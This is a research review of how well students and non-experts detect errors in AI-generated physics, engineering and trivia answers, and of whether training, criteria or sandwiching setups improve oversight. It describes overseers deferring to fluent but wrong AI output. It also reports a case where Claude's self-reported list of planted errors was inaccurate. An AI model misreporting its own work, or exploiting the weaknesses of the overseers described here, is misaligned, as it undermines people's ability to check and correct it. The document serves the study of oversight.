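Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested general strategies on people who already had the knowledge they needed. Seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley worked on the same 20 practice problems over two weeks and saw the same solutions. Four, chosen at random, also learned five strategies, such as first trying a similar problem with fewer variables. Their copies of the solutions also showed where each strategy was used.

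All seven students took a five-problem test before and after the practice. Each trained student solved at least two more problems the second time, while no untrained student gained more than one. If the training had made no difference, a gap this clear between the groups would occur by chance about one time in 35. But two of the trained students went from no correct answers to two, which only matched the final scores of two untrained students.

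The untrained students rarely picked up the strategies from the solutions. They had seen four problems solved by building up from small cases, yet none tried this on the similar problem in the final test. They could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, so they had not forgotten them.

Knowing a strategy was not enough either. One trained student spent five minutes on complicated algebra even though she had the list in front of her. She chose the right strategy and solved the problem only after a routine prompt to review her work and the list. A similar prompt would cost an organisation almost nothing. But the test problems were all mathematical and of the same five types as the practice problems, so the study supports explicit teaching and reminders but does not show that the skills transfer to another subject.

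*Improving Problem-solving Through Reflective Training* (Salehi, 2019) reports that a programme based on the practices of good problem solvers improved students' work in a different content area from the one they had trained in. These students also improved more than those who practised several problems and learned only whether their answers were right. The case for training overseers needs this kind of transfer, though the result concerns solving problems rather than checking solutions. The conference abstract also doesn't give an effect size or specify how different the two areas were.

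### What reviews of training have found

In a review for the National Research Council, Resnick traces the hope that studying one subject can train the mind in general back to the defenders of Latin. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth found that students learned a subject better by studying it directly than by studying another subject meant to prepare them for it, and later reviews mostly agreed. Resnick still considered the question open, because few of the courses studied had set out to teach a transferable skill.

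She also found that colleges rarely evaluated their problem-solving courses formally. The most extensive data came from an engineering programme at West Virginia University. After it began, first-year engineering students' grades rose from below the university average to well above it, although their entrance test scores stayed about the same. But these were grades in the students' own courses, and other changes at the university may have contributed to the rise.

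A later and much larger review, *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (Abrami and colleagues, 2008), analysed 117 studies and found an average benefit of about 0.34 standard deviations.

| How the course taught critical thinking | Average benefit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Explicitly, as a separate strand within a subject course | 0.94 |
| Explicitly, as part of the subject lessons | 0.54 |
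| In a general course without a subject | 0.38 |
| Only implicitly, through the subject | 0.09 |

The pattern fits Perkins and Salomon's view that people learn general skills best when teachers name them and connect them to a subject. The evidence is only suggestive, because the courses also differed in other ways. The tests also mostly measured critical thinking, which most people would consider different from checking unfamiliar chemistry.

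Training that exercises a mental capacity has a much worse record. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) combined meta-analyses of working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found that the average far transfer was zero. *Why students should not be taught general critical thinking skills* (LSE, 2017), an opinion piece, cites a similar review of more than 130 papers to argue against general courses. But these results are weaker evidence about process-skill training than they might seem, because repeating a memory exercise is very different from learning a method such as checking a limiting case.

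Polya's method, which inspired Reif's early teaching at Berkeley, is the one most like the physics courses, but there is little evidence on whether it helps with unfamiliar subjects. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a research survey posted on an online forum, finds that most structured methods of this kind have been tested badly or not at all. It does report small to medium improvements on tasks unlike those taught from courses in decision-making, statistics and spatial thinking that last a term or two.

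### Short courses with lasting effects

Courses in judgement provide the best evidence that the effects of brief general training can last. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and military clashes. Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some of them to a short course in reasoning about probability. Its lessons included starting from how often similar events had happened in the past and averaging several estimates.

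In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) report the results of four years of forecasting tournaments. Less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of forecasts made over the following months by 6–11%. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

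The effects of training against biased thinking have also lasted. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a single training session that used either a computer game or a video. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the video reduced it by about 19% at both times. The improvement extended to types of problems that the training had not covered.

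Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, then tested the game's effect on a task that students did not connect with it. The 290 graduate students analysed a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those scheduled to train before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which people tend to favour when they look only for evidence that supports their first idea. An overseer who looks only for signs that an AI system is right makes a similar mistake. But the case included the information the students needed to choose well, whereas an overseer checking a solution that uses the wrong moment of inertia has to get the right one from elsewhere.

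A study of statistics training tested more directly whether skills carry over to another subject. Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, taught people why large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from either sports or ability testing. When tested immediately, they did about as well in the other subject as in the one they had practised. After two weeks they had lost some of the benefit in the other subject, though they still did better than untrained people. A course for overseers should therefore test them in a new subject weeks later, because a same-day test could overstate how well the skills carry over.

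Forecasting is an imperfect guide to checking a derivation. A forecaster can improve by making every estimate slightly more accurate, and starting from past frequencies helps in predicting almost any event. In a derivation, one false step can make the whole answer wrong, and past frequencies don't show where that step is.

A better Brier score, which is the average squared error of someone's probability estimates, does not by itself show that they have become a better checker. Suppose 5% of an AI system's solutions are wrong. An overseer who gives every solution a 50% chance of being wrong has a Brier score of 0.25. If training teaches them to say 5% every time, the score falls to 0.0475, an improvement of 81%, but they still can't tell a wrong solution from a right one, so their d′ is zero. Forecasters can also improve their scores by telling likely events from unlikely ones.

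The forecasting and statistics courses also taught rules that people could apply with everyday knowledge. Some technical checks need no more than that, such as running a program on an empty list. Others depend on facts about the unfamiliar subject, which a mechanics course does not teach. The evidence on transfer favours a course that names each check as a general method, has people practise it in several subjects and reminds them to use it. Overseers would probably also need a short list of extreme cases with known answers for each new subject, written by someone who knows the field. No experiment has tested whether such a list is enough.

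## Studies of students judging AI-generated physics and engineering solutions

Since 2023, researchers have asked physics and engineering students to judge AI-generated solutions. These studies are closer to oversight than the experiments with human-written mistakes, because the solutions have the fluency of real AI output. But most of the students had studied the subject, so they knew more than a non-expert overseer would.

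### Judging without training

Early versions of ChatGPT often got physics wrong, and students often failed to notice. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 39 university students half an hour to solve four problems adapted from a physics competition for schools. 27 of the students could use ChatGPT, and the other 12 could use a search engine. The ChatGPT users averaged 1.04 points out of 12, significantly less than the search-engine users' 1.83. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and most of the search-engine users took part online, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

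The ChatGPT users could mark each answer they received as good, neutral or bad. They marked 47% as good, while physicists judged only about 22% to be correct. Krupp and colleagues report that students accepted 91% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones. The 57% probably excludes answers marked as neutral, because if students had accepted 57% of all the wrong answers, they would have marked about 65% of answers as good, not 47%. They probably accepted closer to a third of all the wrong answers. Either way, they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they were lenient.

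Many of them also skipped describing the problem, the step physics courses begin with. In 42% of cases they simply pasted the question into ChatGPT, and they took 62% of their final answers straight from its replies. One student admitted giving ChatGPT more of the work as time ran out.

Whether students notice a wrong answer seems to depend on how well they know the topic. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) gave 102 first- and second-year physics students three questions with four answers each. The researchers told the students that ChatGPT had written all the answers, but had written the one correct answer to each question themselves. The students rated the accuracy and language of every answer and estimated how many points they would have earned on each question in an exam.

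One question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster. One of ChatGPT's answers correctly named the solid cylinder but gave the false reason that its moment of inertia is higher, when it is lower. Most of the students had seen the question in their homework a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct answer 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy and ChatGPT's answers about 2.1 on average. On this question and one about waves, students who expected to earn more points saw a bigger difference between the correct answer and the others.

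That relationship disappeared on a question that most students could not answer. They had to explain why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle when someone stirs the water. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which creates a flow towards the centre that carries the paper along. One of ChatGPT's answers credited "the natural balancing of the currents", and students rated it almost as accurate as the correct answer. The researchers describe the two ratings as equal in the abstract, but their own test found a significant difference. Even a person who knows no fluid mechanics could ask what pushes the paper towards the middle rather than the edge, and see that ChatGPT's answer doesn't explain it.

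Students also tended to rate an answer as more accurate when they rated its language highly. Dahlkemper and colleagues think good writing made wrong answers more convincing. But their language score included how easy an answer was to understand, and a correct explanation may be easier to understand.

Even strong students can miss errors in AI output. In *Developing and Evaluating a Large Language Model-Based Automated Feedback System*, Maus, Tschisgale and colleagues (2025) gave entrants in the German Physics Olympiad AI-generated comments on their own solutions. The comments contained mistakes in 13 of 64 cases. Students rated the comments with mistakes 4.3 out of 5 on average for factual correctness, compared with 4.4 for those without, and only two students pointed out a mistake in writing, even though they had just worked on the same problem themselves. But 13 cases are few, some of the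 mistakes were minor, and the researchers asked students for an overall impression rather than asking them to look for errors.

Engineering students did much better in a more recent survey. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four multiple-choice questions with solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two correct and two wrong.

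| Solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, correct | 26 | 12 |

The students wrongly accepted 6 of 76 flawed solutions (7.9%) and wrongly rejected 16 of 76 correct ones (21.1%). One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the counts are clear. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well the students told correct solutions from flawed ones, of about 2.2, which is high. Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from a single question, so the results do not show that engineering students are generally too suspicious. Without that question, the false rejection rate would have been 10.5%, the same as the share of students who accepted the flawed solution about electricity and magnetism.

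The format also made checking easier. The questions came from standard tests of basic concepts, and all the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They could answer each question themselves and check whether GPT-5.1 had chosen the same option, which a non-expert could not do. The survey also asked them beforehand how confident they were at detecting AI errors, which probably made them more alert to errors.

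Students who used AI more often tended to give fewer correct verdicts (correlation −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, meaning confident but wrong output. But their score covered all four solutions, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a correct solution. Frequent users may therefore have been more suspicious of correct solutions rather than more willing to accept wrong ones.

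### Stating criteria and trying the problem first

Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, asked 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay to write down three features they would examine to decide whether a classmate's solution was valid. Most chose features of the physics and the working, such as the diagram, the assumptions, the mathematics and whether the result made sense. The trainees then worked in small groups for about 75 minutes on a problem about the electric field near a charged rod. After this group work, each trainee asked an AI system, usually ChatGPT, to solve the same problem, then read its solution once.

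No trainee accepted the solution straight away. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check one or two things, and four did not accept it. The trainees seemed less lenient than Krupp's students, but all 20 AI solutions were correct, so the result does not show whether they could tell a right solution from a wrong one. Without a comparison group, we also cannot tell whether the preparation made them cautious.

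Their reasons depended on how far they had got with the problem. The eight trainees who had solved at least part of it checked signs, units and assumptions in the AI solution or compared it with their own. The other 12 had struggled with the integrals that add up the field from every piece of the rod, and they could not follow this step in the AI solution either. One wrote, "Since I do not understand the integration steps, I cannot accept the solution". Two of the eight and two of the 12 chose not to accept the solution, so a trainee's verdict did not indicate whether they had understood it.

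People who solved the problem first also risked mistaking an unfamiliar method for a wrong one. One trainee hesitated because the AI solution used a vector approach that the class did not use.

A person who cannot do the integrals can still test the result. The correct formula for the field at right angles to the rod is

E = kQ/(d√(d² + L²))

where Q is the rod's charge, L its length, d the distance from its end and k a constant. From far away, the rod should look like a single point of charge, whose field is kQ/d², and the formula approaches this value when d is much larger than L. Suppose an AI system had written kQ/(d² + L²) instead. That formula passes the same test but fails for a long rod. If somebody keeps lengthening the rod with the same charge on every metre, the wrong formula eventually gives almost no field. Yet every added piece of rod contributes to the field in the same direction,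 so the field cannot shrink.

The worksheet asked the trainees to consider both extremes, and suggested comparing the rod with a simpler system if they had not found the formula. But the 12 who were stuck mainly wanted someone to explain the integrals. People who know that a check exists may still not use it if they focus only on the part of the solution they don't understand.

Criteria from a teacher may help people who don't know how to start evaluating an AI-generated answer. Sadidi and Prestel (2024), in *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content*, asked 39 trainee teachers in Germany to judge teaching materials by ChatGPT. The trainees received definitions of four criteria (clarity, correctness, appropriateness and precision). Of the 20 who commented on the criteria, 18 found them helpful, and one wrote that they would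 otherwise not have known how to evaluate the answer.

The trainees' average rating of ChatGPT's quality fell from 3.16 to 2.66 out of 5. Sadidi and Prestel say the drop was not statistically significant, although a drop of that size among 39 people normally would be. Even a significant drop would not show that the criteria worked, because every trainee received them and there was no comparison group. Fifteen of the trainees had never used ChatGPT, so reading its answers may have lowered their opinion even without the criteria. Some trainees found faults in the answers and still rated them highly, because ChatGPT had impressed them on other tasks.

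Before they received the criteria, the trainees had discussed ChatGPT's plan for a series of lessons on sound. All of them criticised its learning goals for using the verb "understand", because their courses had taught them to choose verbs that describe something a teacher can measure. But 38 of the 39 did not notice that its tasks lacked a real-life context, such as the collapse of a bridge, even though their introductory course had covered such contexts. The assignment had asked for one, so they could have caught the omission by checking the plan against it.

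In a small US study, some students also checked AI output after working on a problem alone. Mirza and Rebello (2025), in *Help or Hype?*, gave 49 college students one problem to solve unaided and a similar one on which they could use ChatGPT. In one problem, a student on a platform throws a firecracker, the wind accelerates it sideways at 7 m/s², and it lands directly below the student. ChatGPT often got the direction of the acceleration wrong. A sketch exposes this mistake, because the firecracker can return only if the wind pushes against the throw. Most students used ChatGPT to help solve the problem, but a few used it to check their own work, and some of these found and corrected ChatGPT's errors. They chose to use it that way, so they may already have been better at physics.

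### Errors made on request

AI systems now solve many course problems correctly, as the 20 solutions in Uruguay show, so a teacher who wants flawed solutions may have to ask for them. In *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, Rape (2026) requested flawed solutions for two exams in a strength of materials course. One prompt instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to make its solution 85% correct but include several errors, and to list the errors separately. Another was for a solution with one minor error.

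Each exam had four questions. Half of the 24 students critiqued AI solutions to two of the questions and solved the other two themselves, while the other half did the reverse. The students averaged 21.15 points out of 25 on the critiques and 19.1 on the problems they solved themselves.

These averages do not show that critiquing is easier than solving, because Rape marked the two tasks differently. For a critique, students earned up to four points each for identifying the errors, explaining them and showing the correct approach, and Rape converted the total to a mark out of 25. A student who cannot start an ordinary problem may earn almost nothing on it but can usually find something to say about a written solution. Rape noticed that the critiques seemed to raise the lowest scores.

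Students averaged lower when critiquing (18) than when solving (21.25) on only one of the eight questions. The AI solution to that question was also the one that Rape considered fundamentally flawed. The question asked for the greatest stress in a bar with a hole and notches. Stress concentrates around such features, but the solution divided the force by the remaining cross-sectional area, which gave a stress two to three times too low at the hole. The exam question included tables for calculating the concentration, so a student could have asked why the solution never used them. Only 12 students critiqued this solution, too few to show that people generally struggle more with serious flaws.

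The way Rape produced the errors raises further doubts. One sample solution contains the phrases "with the erroneous sign convention" and "using the incorrect area formula", and Rape did not edit the solutions before giving them to students. If the students saw such phrases, the errors were much easier to find.

Claude's list of its own errors was also unreliable. One equation listed as wrong is equivalent to its listed correction, which only reverses every sign. Another entry concerns the use of d² as the cross-sectional area of a round rod of diameter d. This is larger than the true area, πd²/4, so it makes the calculated stress too small, but Claude listed the stress as 1.27 times too large. Anyone who plants errors this way needs an expert to check the answer key, or learners could lose marks for approving a correct line.

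### Practising critique or solving a related problem

*Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this question. It compared two ways of preparing students to judge an AI solution. Some students first solved a related problem, while others critiqued an AI solution to the same problem with the help of questions.

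The questions followed the Minnesota Assessment of Problem Solving (MAPS), the published form of Docktor and Heller's rubric. The rolling ball can illustrate its five categories:

- Useful description covers diagrams and lists of known and unknown quantities, such as a drawing that shows both the ball's travel and its spin.
- Physics approach is the choice of principles, such as conservation of energy.
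- Specific application of physics means fitting those principles to the problem, for example by using the moment of inertia of a solid sphere instead of a hoop.
- Mathematical procedures include the algebra, the calculations and any graphs.
- Logical progression is whether the reasoning holds together from the start to the result.

Unlike the Minnesota problem-solving strategy, MAPS has no separate category for checking the answer, so someone could work through all five categories without testing a limiting case.

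The study involved 24 groups of three students, mostly future engineers, from a large introductory course. Fifteen groups spent about 30 minutes solving a problem about a sphere that rolls down a slope, and sketched how its height changes. The other nine groups spent the same time on an AI solution to that problem and answered 15 questions about it, three for each MAPS category.

All the groups then judged an AI solution to a harder problem. In it, a small sphere stuck inside the rim of a spinning bowl rolls down the inner surface once released, and the task is to plot the sphere's height until it passes the bottom. OpenAI's o4-mini set up much of the physics correctly but skipped the numerical calculation that the plot required and described the motion only in general terms. The groups scored this solution in the five categories, explained their scores and said how accurate they thought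 it was.

Many of the groups that had solved the related problem gave the AI solution high scores because it looked polished and organised, and showed no clear sign of having checked its physics. Several others were sceptical, but often because of their own misconceptions. Some made better-founded criticisms, such as that it lacked diagrams and skipped steps.

The groups that had practised critique were more likely to raise the faults that experts had found. Several noticed that the solution lacked the calculation needed for a numerical plot, and some objected that it did not clearly define the symbol for the rolling angle. Their doubts about the solution's accuracy were also more often based on valid objections.

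This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The researchers assigned whole laboratory sections to each task, three to solving and two to critique, so differences between the sections could explain the result. They compared the critiques by reading them for patterns, and they reported most patterns with words such as "many" and "several" instead of counts. Every group judged the same flawed solution, so the study could not measure a detection rate or a false rejection rate.

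The study also did not compare process-skill training with a lack of it. The solving groups received no such training and only worked on a problem. The critique groups had already seen one AI solution and had practised with the same five categories that everyone later used for scoring. During the practice, some of them had said they would check the AI system's sketch of the height against a calculation, an issue close to the main fault in the harder solution. Their advantage may have come from the rubric's questions, having seen an AI solution or knowing what the final task would look like.

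Some of the faults the critique groups found were in presentation. An undefined symbol, for example, makes a solution harder to follow but doesn't make the answer wrong. An overseer who rejected solutions for such faults would reject many correct ones.

MAPS can also give high scores to a wrong solution. Borse and colleagues used it to score o4-mini's solutions to several versions of the bowl problem. When the prompt left out where the sphere started, o4-mini neglected part of the bowl's motion and produced wrong numbers. Its scores still add up to 20 out of 25, four points fewer than the solution with the right numbers. This is reasonable for marking, because a student who does most of the work well deserves credit. But an overseer has to reject a solution for one serious mistake, so a course based on MAPS would also have to teach people which mistakes are serious.

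*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 220 students in a university algorithms course to solving or critique but measured a different outcome. Each of six homework assignments had four exercises, one of which differed between the groups. One group solved that exercise, while the other asked ChatGPT to solve it and then judged the solution. The groups swapped tasks halfway through the term. The researchers chose exercises that ChatGPT consistently got wrong or left incomplete.

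On the midterm exam, the students who had judged AI solutions averaged 60.7 points out of 101, and those who had solved the exercises averaged 61.8. The data are compatible with judging AI solutions having any effect from lowering scores by 4.8 points to raising them by 2.6. By the final exam, every student had done both tasks, so total scores could no longer be used to compare the tasks. The groups also did equally well on questions from each half of the course.

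Critique can therefore replace a small amount of problem-solving without much harm to what students learn about algorithms. The trial does not show whether critique made students better at judging AI solutions, because its exams measured how well they solved problems. In a handout about the trial, Dickey and colleagues suggest that, besides finding the mistake in each flawed solution, students may need to fix it and reflect on it.

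### Criteria, first attempts and missing knowledge

Some of these studies prepared students to judge AI solutions and others measured both kinds of mistake, but none did both.

| Study | Preparation | Solutions or answers judged | Rates for both kinds of mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krupp and colleagues | None | Correct and wrong | Yes |
| Deutsch and Oca | None | Correct and wrong | Yes |
| Suárez and González | Own criteria and an attempt at the problem | Correct only | No |
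| Rape | Sample question and marking rubric | Mostly with errors made on request | No |
| Borse and colleagues | Rubric questions or a related problem | One incomplete solution | No |

Criteria seem to change what people look at. In Borse's study, the groups that had practised with the MAPS questions commented more on individual steps and less on overall polish. This shift is useful, but it could lead people to object to correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and none of these studies can rule that out. An overseer given a broad criterion such as "correctness" must also work out largely on their own how to judge it. A specific question, such as "what pushes the paper towards the middle?", gives them a way to do so.

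The evidence on whether students check AI solutions better after attempting the problem themselves is mixed. An attempt gave eight of the trainees in Uruguay something to compare with the AI solution. It did not help the Olympiad entrants notice mistakes in AI comments, and many of Borse's groups accepted a polished solution just after solving a related problem. For non-experts, whose attempts will usually fail, the main benefit may be finding out which step they cannot judge. They could then ask an expert about that step alone, which would take less of the expert's time than checking the whole solution.

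How much a lack of knowledge matters depends on the error. In one example from the handout by Dickey and colleagues, a roller coaster is built from pieces of track, each a series of steps up and down, and the track must never go below the ground. The AI solution records only the change in height from the start of each piece to its end, so it treats a piece that goes one step down and then one step up as level. If that piece started at ground level, it would run underground. A person who draws the piece can see the mistake without knowing anything about algorithms.

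In another example, the task is to find an efficient way to turn any puzzle about adding numbers to reach a target into one about multiplying them. The AI solution replaces each number a with 2ᵃ. The arithmetic is correct, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, but the conversion is inefficient because the new numbers can be extremely long. The number 1,000,000 has seven digits, while 2 to the power of 1,000,000 has more than 300,000. The method works on small numbers, so to reject it, an overseer has to know that a valid conversion must not make the puzzle so much longer to write down.

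## Experiments with non-experts who oversee AI answers

Most of the students who judged AI solutions knew something about the subject. AI safety researchers have tested people who know much less, using questions about surgery, law and graduate-level science. Few of these questions need a long derivation, but the experiments show what people do when they can't work out an answer and an AI system offers one.

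Several of the experiments build on a design called sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose questions that an AI model answers better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to find the right answers with help from the model but not from experts. Because the researchers have an answer key, they can see which of the model's mistakes the participants accepted.

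Deference means accepting an AI system's answer in the belief that it is more likely to be right than one's own. A participant who always defers gets the same score as the model, so researchers usually take a score above the model's as a sign that oversight helped. When a question has two possible answers, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one, so participants' choices show how often they reject wrong answers (the detection rate) and correct ones (the false rejection rate).

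### Two early results

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version of the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an Anthropic chatbot and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from exams, ranging from high school to professional level. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could ask the chatbot anything.

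| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot clearly beat both people alone and the chatbot alone. But the averages come from only eight people, because the researchers left out two others who did better unaided than the chatbot did. The participants were also overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

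Results on GPQA, a set of science questions from 2023, were less hopeful. Experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, specialists score about 65% on the hardest 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond, when the question is in their own field. Experts from other fields score 34%, even with access to the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Someone who knew the answer to one question in eight and guessed the rest would score about 34%.

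AI models have since outscored the specialists. In December 2025, the trade publication R&D World listed GPQA Diamond scores of 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the benchmark among its legacy tests.

The questions therefore no longer fit the sandwiching design, and even a specialist would have trouble overseeing these models by answering the questions first. Suppose a specialist is right 65% of the time, a model is right 93% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, it will be the model about seven times in eight. If the specialist always trusted their own answer, most of the model answers they rejected would be correct.

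### Knowing some answers and trusting the model for the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts of Bowman's experiment to find out how people had outperformed the chatbot. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

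A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who scores 57% on questions with four options might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The chatbot was also right 57% of the time when asked a question directly. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, they will score about 76%, close to the participants' average of 75%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the chatbot does equally well on the others, so the close match is partly luck. Still, people could have achieved this score without finding a flaw in any of the chatbot's arguments.

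The message counts are weaker evidence, because a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The story questions did not show the same pattern. Participants could not have known those answers beforehand, and some asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. The text gave them an independent way to check the chatbot, just as the wording of a problem gives an overseer a way to check a solution.

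As models improve, people will gain less by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest, because a better model will usually be right on the questions they could answer themselves.

### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary test with questions that few participants could answer alone. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first guessed on their own and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The model had earlier answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

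People who only questioned the model got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its original answers. Those who also read both arguments got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), contains enough detail to estimate how often participants caught wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones. Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must have rejected about 18% of the correct answers. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means they had only a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

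Even this overstates how often people found a mistake by looking for one. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or did both. The other 12 included slips, guesses and one person who already knew the answer.

Reading both arguments seemed to reduce deference. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, with no sign of doing worse on the others. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, so another experiment would have to confirm that result.

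Participants also took tests of general reasoning ability, which covered numeracy, formal logic and resisting answers that are tempting but wrong. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and logic (0.15), and not significantly with resisting tempting answers. None of these scores predicted accuracy in the researchers' fuller statistical models. With only four questions per person, an individual's accuracy depends heavily on luck, which would hide all but a strong relationship. Still, the results do not support the idea that a good reasoner can judge answers in any subject.

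### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, participants had more time and could search the web. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who worked through 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a third estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

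About half the participants, chosen at random, also received research guidance that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by a single word, and the guidance suggested looking up both words first, then checking the rest of the sentence.

The guidance did not help. Participants who received it got 73% of the questions right, and those who did not got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, the guidance lowered accuracy significantly, from 74% to 72%. In the second wave of 39, who had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for most correct answers, it made no significant difference.

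Participants scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer from GPT-4, so on average they rejected right answers slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones. They could still have had some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who corrected 3 of the 12 wrong answers and rejected 3 of the 36 right ones would also score 75%, with a d′ of about 0.7. Participants did move less strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong.

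Yet participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. A person who weighed the evidence well would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they learned more. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits an existing belief. When participants found no evidence against an answer, they often took that as a reason to trust it. One who had struggled to understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

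Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and on some of them the easiest sources to find might mislead anyone. To separate these two explanations, the trial would have needed a randomly chosen group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

Recchia and colleagues did recruit ten people outside the trial to work this way. They averaged 73%, the same as people who had seen the AI's answer and its guidance. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the trial. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the trial, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions, but seeing an answer may move everyone's scores towards the model's, which would help poor researchers and hold back good ones. If so, a course that made people better researchers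 might show little benefit unless they did some of their research before seeing the AI's answer.

The quality of the guidance also limits what the trial can show. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% were. The trial shows that people gained nothing from GPT-4's suggestions of which facts to look up, but looking up the facts behind an answer may still be useful.

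### Which kinds of help lead to deference

Other kinds of AI help have worked better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker reported low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

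| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict, quotations and reasoning | More accurate | Less accurate |
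| Arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

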